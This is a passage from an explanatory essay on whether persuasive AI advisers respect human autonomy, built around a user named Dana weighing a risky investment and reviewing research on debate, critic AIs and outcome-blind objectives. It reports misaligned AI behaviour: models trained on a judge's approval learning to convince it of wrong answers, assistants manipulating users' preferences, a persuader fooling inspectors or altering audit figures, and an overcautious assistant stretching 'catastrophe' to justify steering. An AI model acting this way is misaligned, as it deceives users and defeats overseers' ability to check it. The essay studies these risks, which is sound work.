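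Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge who can check only simple steps could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many games. A judge checking a single AI's answers, with no opponent to help, is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge may need to inspect only a small part of the debate. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, since real people and AIs are not perfect players.

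In practice, an argument can be so tangled that the honest side can't find the flaw in it, so a debater's failure to refute a claim doesn't prove the claim true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) discusses these "obfuscated arguments".

An opponent can also supply what the assistant leaves out. In the ten-fact example, it would mention the five favourable facts and return Dana's estimate to 50%. But suppose there were thirty unfavourable facts and five favourable ones, and each side had time to present five. Her estimate would still be 50%, although all thirty-five facts would make her almost certain the restaurant would fail.

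### What the experiments found

The most encouraging early result came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). People answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read, after following a debate between two models that had the text. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, other people could question a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

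Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and use the one most likely to win over a judge. With AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they defended the truth. This suggests that an opponent could help with the problem behind the reversal test, which is that a strong enough persuader can convince people of either side.

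Later experiments used judges who had their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after help. For Khan and colleagues, "before" is the accuracy of people who had no help.

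| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, about half of the people who started with the right answer ended up wrong after a lone adviser argued against it.

But an adviser that argues for a random side is a poor stand-in for Dana's assistant, which argues only for what it has concluded. The experiment by Carro and colleagues allows a more relevant comparison, because it also tested five models weaker than the debaters. Before seeing any debate, these models answered 85% to 93% of the same kind of question correctly. People would therefore have done far better by accepting one of those models' answers than by judging the debates themselves. The facts were probably in the models' training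 data, so the advantage might be smaller for a forecast.

The results are also weaker when the judge already has all the evidence. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found that in such cases debate helped AI judges little compared with answering directly, and could hurt if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

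Style can distort a debate too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a questionable technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average may overstate the effect elsewhere. People were also right 63% of the time when the true account came first and 41% when it came second, an effect that could favour Dana's assistant, since she will normally hear from it first.

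Debate may be more useful for training an assistant than for advising Dana directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. When they also trained a critic to attack its solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. They had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because otherwise it won nearly every time by writing at length.

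Debate helps people judge some factual questions, and it can make a model more accurate on problems with known answers. Nobody has yet shown that debate would help someone like Dana more than a single honest adviser with a good record would.

### Why debate helps less with values

In their holiday example, Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can say which of two destinations she prefers, so the debaters supply only facts about passports. But when Dana asks how much she should risk for her friend, her preference itself is in doubt.

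Suppose one AI argues that she would regret letting him down, and the other that she would regret losing her security. Both may be right, and then neither can catch the other in a lie. Splitting the disagreement into smaller parts won't lead to a fact she can look up, because she would still have to decide how much each regret should count. If she sides with the AI that describes the regret more vividly, she will have decided based on style.

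Researchers would also struggle to measure whether a debate had improved her answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues include value judgments among the tasks that most need debate, but they tested it only on maths, where they could check the answers.

A debate might still help Dana with the factual parts of her decision, such as whether her friend has another investor. It could also raise considerations she hadn't thought of, and an opponent would make it harder for the assistant to present its caution as common sense. She would get most of these benefits from hearing both sides, without having to pick a winner.

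### An AI on Dana's side

A personal advocate would work for Dana instead of arguing for an assigned side. Whenever the assistant tried to persuade her, the advocate would read the conversation and tell her what was wrong or missing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the closest test. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding a critic free to agree or disagree made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so Dana might need only one short review instead of a whole debate.

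In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked much less after the critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all their judges were AIs. But Dana could easily make the same mistake and stop checking the rent because she assumes the advocate has done it.

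If Dana can't judge the assistant's comparison, she can't fully judge the advocate's review of it either. She could ask a third AI to check the advocate, but then she would have to trust the third AI.

This regress can stop at a claim she can check. Suppose the advocate tells her, "The comparison counts restaurants that shut for the winter as failures. Here are three that are open again." She can phone all three. She would never have found the mistake herself, but now she can confirm it. If the advocate instead tells her that it found nothing wrong, she can only trust it.

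The advocate's record can give Dana more reason to trust it. Researchers could run the planted-error test on the advocate instead of on human readers, and Dana could understand the score without understanding the arguments. She would have to trust whoever ran the test, but many others could repeat it, and not all of them would have to be AIs.

**Shared errors.** An advocate built on the same model as the assistant will tend to miss the assistant's mistakes. Carro and colleagues found something similar in panels of seven AI judges discussing a debate. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, which may explain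 part of the difference.

The two AIs could share values as well as errors. If both put more weight on security than Dana does, the advocate will not flag advice that is too cautious for her. The advocate's maker could reduce this risk by telling it to look for errors and omissions and not to recommend a decision.

An advocate much weaker than the assistant will miss its subtler mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite research by Joshua Engels and others in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. If the advocate is much stronger than the assistant, Dana has a new persuader she can't evaluate, and it may talk her out of good advice.

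So the user wants an advocate about as capable as the assistant but with different weaknesses. That may be hard to find, since the most accurate models also make the most similar errors. A human adviser is more likely to have different weaknesses, but may be unable to follow the assistant's reasoning.

### Is better-placed trust enough?

A second AI lets Dana judge part of the case for herself whenever it points out a fault she can verify. For example, if the advocate proves that the comparison counted winter closures as failures, she can drop the comparison for a reason she has assessed. She still has to rely on trust for whatever she can't verify, so if she accepts the comparison because the advocate approved it, she is deferring to two AIs instead of one.

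Such trust can be enough for her autonomy when the question is factual. She can govern herself by choosing an adviser for good reasons, and having independent advisers gives her better reasons because each can expose the other's mistakes. The arrangement is then closer to having another solicitor read the lease. Her trust is not enough if the AIs only look independent, or if she has no idea how often the advocate misses an error.

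Dana needs to know how much of her belief rests on trust. After watching a debate, she may feel that she worked out the answer herself, when she really just believed whichever AI sounded more expert.

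## Could a persuader far beyond human ability respect autonomy at all?

Most of the protections considered so far depend on someone who can keep up with the assistant, such as another solicitor or a second AI of about the same ability. Suppose Dana's assistant is a superhuman persuader, much better at changing minds than the best humans, and no person or other AI can reliably find its mistakes. It is still honest and aims at her good. Human psychology may set limits that make such a system impossible, but experiments haven't found them yet. There are three arguments that such a system, if possible, could not respect Dana's autonomy, however well it behaved.

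### If it knows what she will do, who is deciding?

Suppose the assistant can predict how Dana will respond to anything it might say. Let M be the set of messages it is permitted to send, which here means every honest one, including no message at all. Let C be the set of choices open to her, investing or declining. Then there is a function

f: M → C

that gives, for each permitted message, the choice she will make after receiving it. If the assistant knows f, then by sending the message m it selects the choice f(m). Part of the function might look like this:

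| Message | Dana's choice |
|---|---|
| An account of the restaurant that starts with the lease | Declines |
| The same account, starting with the loyal customers | Invests |
| A question about how she would feel if she said no | Invests |
| Nothing | Invests |

If every permitted message led Dana to the same choice, the assistant would have no influence. Here some messages lead to one choice and some to the other, so the assistant can get whichever result it prefers. Keeping quiet doesn't avoid this, because silence is one of the messages and the assistant knows which choice it leads to. The reversal test is only about whether honest messages could have led Dana either way. In the argument from foresight, the assistant also knows which choice each message leads to, so it seems to decide for her whatever it does.

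An assistant may predict the effects of its messages more or less accurately. Suppose 40 out of 100 honest messages would lead Dana to decline and 60 would lead her to invest. The assistant wants her to decline, so it predicts the effect of each message and picks at random from those it expects to make her decline. If its predictions are right 80% of the time, that group includes 32 of the 40 messages that would make her decline and 12 of the 60 that would make her invest. The message it picks then has a 32 in 44 chance, or 73%, of making her decline.

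| Accuracy of predictions | Dana declines if the assistant aims at that | Dana declines if it aims at investing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 73% | 14% |
| 95% | 93% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Dana's sister, who knows her well, may have some of this power already. A superhuman persuader would be close to the bottom row.

### Why predicting someone isn't controlling her

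Anyone can predict the answer Dana will get if she works out a year's rent, but nobody has chosen that answer for her. Her decision about investing in the restaurant could be similar. Perhaps she would decline after any honest account of this lease, and invest after any honest account of a better one. Her choice would depend on the lease, not on the assistant's wording. The assistant could still keep the lease from her, but so could any adviser who had read it, and a duty to tell her would take that power away.

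So foresight gives the assistant control over Dana's choice only if the choice varies with the wording even when the facts are the same, the assistant can predict how, and it picks its words based on which choice they will lead to.

Dana can make her choice less sensitive to wording, for instance by listing the facts in her own order and waiting a week. That will help less with a close question, such as how much to risk for a friend, because a turn of phrase might sway almost anyone on it. She can't change the assistant's ability to predict her.

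If she knew how the assistant picked its words, she could try to correct for that. A perfectly rational listener, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, would disregard the wording if she knew the assistant always used whatever would make her decline. Real people can't disregard wording at will, so the best hope of avoiding control is to change how the assistant picks its words.

### Choosing words without regard to the result

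Under an outcome-blind rule, the assistant would choose its words by a standard that ignores which option Dana takes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to train AI systems along these lines. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method removes the system's incentive to change those beliefs, rather than trying to specify which ones it should encourage.

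Ordinary training rewards an action for all its effects, including any that come from the system changing what a person believes. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through her beliefs. To calculate it, the designers choose a default action, estimate how her beliefs would have developed after that action, and work out the reward for every other action as if her beliefs had developed the same way.

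Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, this agent will take the short route, because it can respond to the change even though it has no reason to cause it.

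The same method could apply to Dana. Suppose the assistant scores each message on how well it informs her, and adds 10 points if she keeps her savings. Suppose also that she would invest after the default message.

| Message | How well it informs her | Her choice | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 8 | Invests | 8 | 8 |
| Summary slanted against the restaurant | 6 | Declines | 16 | 6 |

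The path-specific score treats Dana as investing in both cases, so neither message gets the bonus, and the assistant sends the balanced summary. It still knows that she will invest after reading it, but it didn't choose the words for that reason. Similarly, a doctor may know that a diagnosis will frighten a patient without giving it to frighten him.

A system with no incentive to influence people may still influence them a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", so that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose users grow more interested in the topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the change in users' preferences, and it didn't make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some change.

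Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while hearing from many sides. That reason applies less to someone who takes most of her questions to one assistant. Developers also have to make sure that their standard for judging messages doesn't end up rewarding outcomes. For example, if they measured how well a message informed users by asking whether it had helped, the assistant could score higher by steering Dana towards whichever choice would please her.

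### What the rule costs when one option is disastrous

In the ice cream example, the agent gives up 9 of its 10 points, which seems reasonable if it avoids pushing anyone into a river. The rule is harder to accept when it stops an AI from preventing harm. Suppose the restaurant has an 85% chance of failing, so that people in Dana's position would lose £46,500 on average by investing. Out of 100 of them, 30 would invest after the most informative summary, and only 5 after the most effective honest message. The outcome-blind rule would therefore lead 25 more people to invest, and they would lose about £1.16 million in total. Some of them might accept that loss for a friend's sake, but probably not all.

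The case is much worse when a man tells an AI that he is about to kill himself. If the AI could stop him with honest words, it would be monstrous for it to choose the most informative summary of his situation without considering what he might do next.

Part of this drawback is avoidable, because an assistant can ignore which option Dana takes and still pay attention to what is at stake. It could follow a rule of starting with whatever matters most to the decision. Any reasonable ordering would put the risk of losing her savings near the top, whether or not hearing about it changed her mind.

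The rule could also make an exception for catastrophes, letting the assistant aim at a result if one option would probably kill someone or leave them destitute. This would give the assistant back some of the control the rule was meant to remove, because it would have to judge what counts as a catastrophe, and an overcautious assistant might stretch the term. Dana could set the limit herself in advance, and the assistant could tell her when it had moved from just informing her to trying to stop her. Losing £60,000 at 52 would hurt, but it probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe if she kept her home and her income.

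### What if the AI can make her glad?

Suppose the assistant talks Dana out of investing, and a year later she says she is grateful. Her gratitude would normally be evidence that the assistant treated her well, especially on the view that a choice is hers if she endorses it on reflection. But it is weak evidence if the assistant could have made her equally grateful for a bad decision.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made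 the original request.

In another example, Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but one exposure turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates them at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at the time would keep showing him the material, because it loses 100 points on the first exposure but is 800 points ahead after ten. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, and the later Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best by both standards.

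We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a man who hates opera until someone takes him to one, and then loves it. Most people would call that an education. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story but keeping the mathematics can make an influence seem welcome.

They compare eight objectives that a system could have when a person's views may change:

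| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her view at each moment | It changes her views so that she is easier to please, as with Bob |
| Her final view | It can do anything to her if she ends up approving |
| Her initial view | It holds her to that view after she has good reason to change it |
| The views she would have come to without the system | It can't help her improve on those views, and may still influence her badly |
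| Her view at each moment, without altering how her views develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate view, with no regard for later | It may give her clickbait, which pleases her now but costs her trust |
| One view chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every view she could come to hold | It can often do nothing, because those views conflict |

Carroll and colleagues put the method of Farquhar and colleagues in the fourth group. Their objection to that group uses an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy, and if left alone he never tries. A system that serves the ambition he would have had anyway will push him into a life he comes to hate. So a system can drastically change someone's views while serving only views it didn't cause.

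The last objective in the table comes closest to requiring consent. It allows the system to act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. A Dana who keeps her savings and a Dana who puts them into the restaurant might both want to have known about the winter rent, so the assistant could tell her about it. But it couldn't talk her out of the plan if the two would disagree about whether it should have, as they probably would.

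Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

Manufactured approval is also less of a problem if the assistant has no reason to manufacture it. If the assistant followed an outcome-blind rule and its developers had never rewarded it for gratitude, Dana's approval would be a by-product of the conversation. She could learn roughly as much from it as from her approval of a frank talk with her sister.

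Dana could also rely on judgments that the assistant hasn't influenced. Before the conversation, she could write down what would make her feel badly treated, such as learning that it had kept something from her. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) suggests a stronger version for digital minds, in which saved copies of a mind's earlier states could review the effects of a change and approve or veto it. This would protect a mind against being talked into things its earlier self rejected, but it would also block changes the mind was right to accept, just as someone who grew up in a cult might once have vetoed ever leaving it.

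### A kind master is still a master

An outcome-blind assistant may still have the power to change Dana's mind in either direction, even if it never uses that power. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that power of this kind can make a person unfree. On his republican view of freedom, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

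Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare. Such an AI might never harm anyone, but people would depend on its continuing goodwill. In his words, "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to spend their lives trying to please it.

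Sparrow has in mind an AI that could destroy humanity, while Dana's assistant can only talk. Whether honest talk counts as interference depends largely on the argument from foresight. The assistant has little power over Dana if her choice depends on the facts about the lease, but if it can bring about either choice through its wording, it has power over her even in weeks when she doesn't use the assistant.

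One answer is that people can check the persuader's power from outside. Pettit accepts that a government can interfere in citizens' lives without dominating them if they can effectively contest its decisions. Dana's assistant might likewise answer to a regulator and a court, and have an off switch. Sparrow replies that contesting works only if those in power must give way when they fail to convince people. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could defeat attempts to limit it. He also doubts that anyone could design a superintelligence that was unable to act against people's interests.

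If inspectors asked a superhuman persuader why it had advised Dana as it did, it might reassure them whether or not the advice was sound. They could instead randomly give some users a plain list of facts in place of a conversation, then compare how many in each group invested and how much they lost. The assistant couldn't persuade an inspector who saw only those figures. Such checks could work if the assistant could only talk to its users, but they would fail if it could alter the figures or persuade the people who decide whether to act on them.

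In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overrule or remove him. People who would still welcome a perfectly good God must think that some domination is acceptable. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as we can be while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons.

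To support this, Luck imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that good parenting requires some power over children.

On this reply, a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, but the loss may be worth it. The examples are also very different from Dana's case, because she isn't planning to kill anyone and the money is her own. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power, and notes that adults don't have the vulnerability that justifies power over children.

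### Should a superhuman speaker have free speech?

Bostrom and Shulman write that freedom of speech, among other rights, would "require adaptation" for AIs with superhuman abilities. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. They discuss it mainly as a question of what society would owe AIs that have moral status, and they put forward all their proposals very tentatively.

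The analogy is helpful because campaign finance laws limit how far one speaker can dominate a debate, even with true statements. But a billionaire's advantage is mostly in how often people hear him, so a spending cap reduces it directly. A superhuman persuader would also have an advantage in choosing its words. If Dana's assistant could send her only one sentence a week, it could still search through every honest sentence for the one that would change her mind.

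Bostrom and Shulman also list safeguards for the people being persuaded. Society could set stricter standards for informed consent, and require people to use special interfaces or "guardian AIs" when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. It could also restrict the use of such systems until it had developed more precise defences. Only the restriction doesn't depend on anyone matching the persuader's ability, which by assumption no guardian AI could do in Dana's case.

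Bostrom and Shulman also warn about changes that people choose for themselves. Someone may change her motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and the new motives may then make her unwilling to change back. They recommend avoiding many permanent choices early on, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

### Could greater ability mean more autonomy?

The ability that makes the persuader a threat in all three arguments also makes it better at finding and explaining reasons. A brilliant teacher can find the example that lets a student see why a rule is true, instead of leaving her to memorise it. A superhuman persuader might similarly help Dana understand the comparison with other restaurants, which no present assistant could explain to her in an evening. If autonomy means responding to reasons that she can assess, she would have more of it afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman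 describe advanced AI as a possible "epistemic prosthesis" that could let people recognise more truths and judge complex issues with little effort.

Arguably, an AI could also become a superhuman persuader through rational persuasion alone. Often the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really would benefit her and show her the evidence. An AI that knew far more than any human adviser could find many more such actions. It might discover that another tenant wants to share the friend's kitchen, which would cut the rent enough to make the restaurant a sensible investment. Dana would then agree at once, without being tricked. Whatever manipulation could add, the AI's skill at finding good options might already make it far more persuasive than any human.

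Persuasion doesn't always work this way. People exaggerate benefits and play on envy because those methods often succeed. Governments have given accurate information about diet and exercise for years, and many people haven't changed their habits. But those campaigns may have failed because they offered something people didn't much want, such as effort now in return for better health in thirty years. A superhuman persuader could look for a kind of exercise Dana would enjoy.

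Even wholly rational persuasion could lead to domination. As Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, Lyndon Johnson had little formal authority, but he gained influence over senators by arranging exchanges of committee seats that gave them places they preferred. An AI that arranged such beneficial exchanges for millions of people could become very powerful, because each of them would be better off accepting its help. Any one person who refused would lose the benefit and do almost nothing to limit its power.

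Whether such an AI would increase Dana's autonomy depends on how talking to it affects her judgment. Researchers could run the planted-error test on people before and after they talk to the AI, including arguments from other sources. The AI would have improved people's judgment if they caught more errors afterward without rejecting more sound arguments, but it would only have convinced them if they became more confident without catching more errors.

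### Honest, kind and wrong about ethics

The arguments so far mostly assume that the persuader is right. An honest and kind persuader could still be mistaken, and its skill would then spread the mistake. If we're wrong about whether a restaurant will succeed, we eventually find out, but we don't discover errors about right and wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant sincerely concludes that friendship gives nobody a special claim on our help, and can convince almost everyone. Dana would turn her friend down with a clear conscience, and millions of others would do the same. If the assistant was wrong, there would be few people left who disagreed with it and could point out the mistake.

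The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of questions. If an AI had a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent moral questions, the chance that it was wrong on at least one would be about 65%. A human philosopher would probably do worse, but other people usually challenge a philosopher's errors.

Training a model on human approval could widen the gap between being persuasive and being right, even if professional philosophers graded the arguments. Formal proofs would avoid this problem, but only for the limited range of questions they can settle. Developers could also penalise a model for persuading judges to accept a provably wrong answer, but they would have to hope that the training carried over to philosophy, where they can seldom prove an answer wrong.

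Philosophy has no agreed standard for what makes an argument good. Mathematicians can check a proof against rules that don't depend on how convincing anyone finds it. Before formal logic, people might reasonably have thought that a proof was good only to the extent that it convinced them, and philosophy may still be at that stage. If so, we can't yet say precisely what an AI should aim for in a moral argument other than agreement, which a superhuman persuader can win without being right. Some people who worry about this would pause AI development for decades to work on the problem.

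Others are more hopeful, because AI could greatly reduce the work of testing arguments for consistency, cross-examining them and comparing them on many questions at once. These methods help scientists correct their errors and might help philosophers do the same, although philosophers don't seem to make progress in quite the same way. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, but still sees reasons to think AI could do philosophy well, without claiming that success is guaranteed.

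Finding a standard might not be enough either, because people may reject any standard that rules out beliefs they care deeply about. An AI could perhaps persuade them to accept it, but their acceptance would do little to justify the standard if the AI could also have persuaded them to accept a bad one.

### What each view needs to be true

These positions are compatible with one another to a surprising extent, because they make claims about different things.

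| Position | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| By choosing its words, the AI chooses her decision | Her choice varies with honest wording, and the AI predicts this and uses it |
| A kind persuader still dominates her | It can change her choices at will, and nobody can reliably check or stop it |
| Her later approval proves little | The AI could make her approve of bad results too, and has some reason to |
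| An outcome-blind rule would protect her | Developers can make the AI follow it, and its unintended influence is mostly harmless |
| Free speech needs adapting | Limits on a superhuman speaker would prevent more harm than they caused |
| Greater ability gives her more autonomy | She becomes better at judging reasons, including other people's |
| Rational persuasion alone could be superhuman | The AI can find many options that really benefit people, and they respond to the evidence |
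| A well-meaning AI could mislead everyone about ethics | Its power to convince people outruns its moral accuracy |
| We lack a standard for good philosophical argument | Agreement and argument as we know them can't reliably separate sound philosophy from persuasive philosophy |

For example, an AI could give Dana better reasons than anyone else and still dominate her, if nobody could stop it. It could also follow an outcome-blind rule about her savings and still mislead her about what friends owe each other, because it would choose the account it judged most informative, and that judgment could be mistaken.

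Researchers could test some of these conditions now. They could give thousands of people the same facts about an investment in many honest wordings and measure how much their choices varied. They could then ask a model to predict each person's choice from the wording and what it knew about that person. If wording made little difference, even perfect foresight would give the model little control. If it made a large difference and the predictions improved with each new model, the argument from foresight would apply well before anyone built a superhuman persuader.
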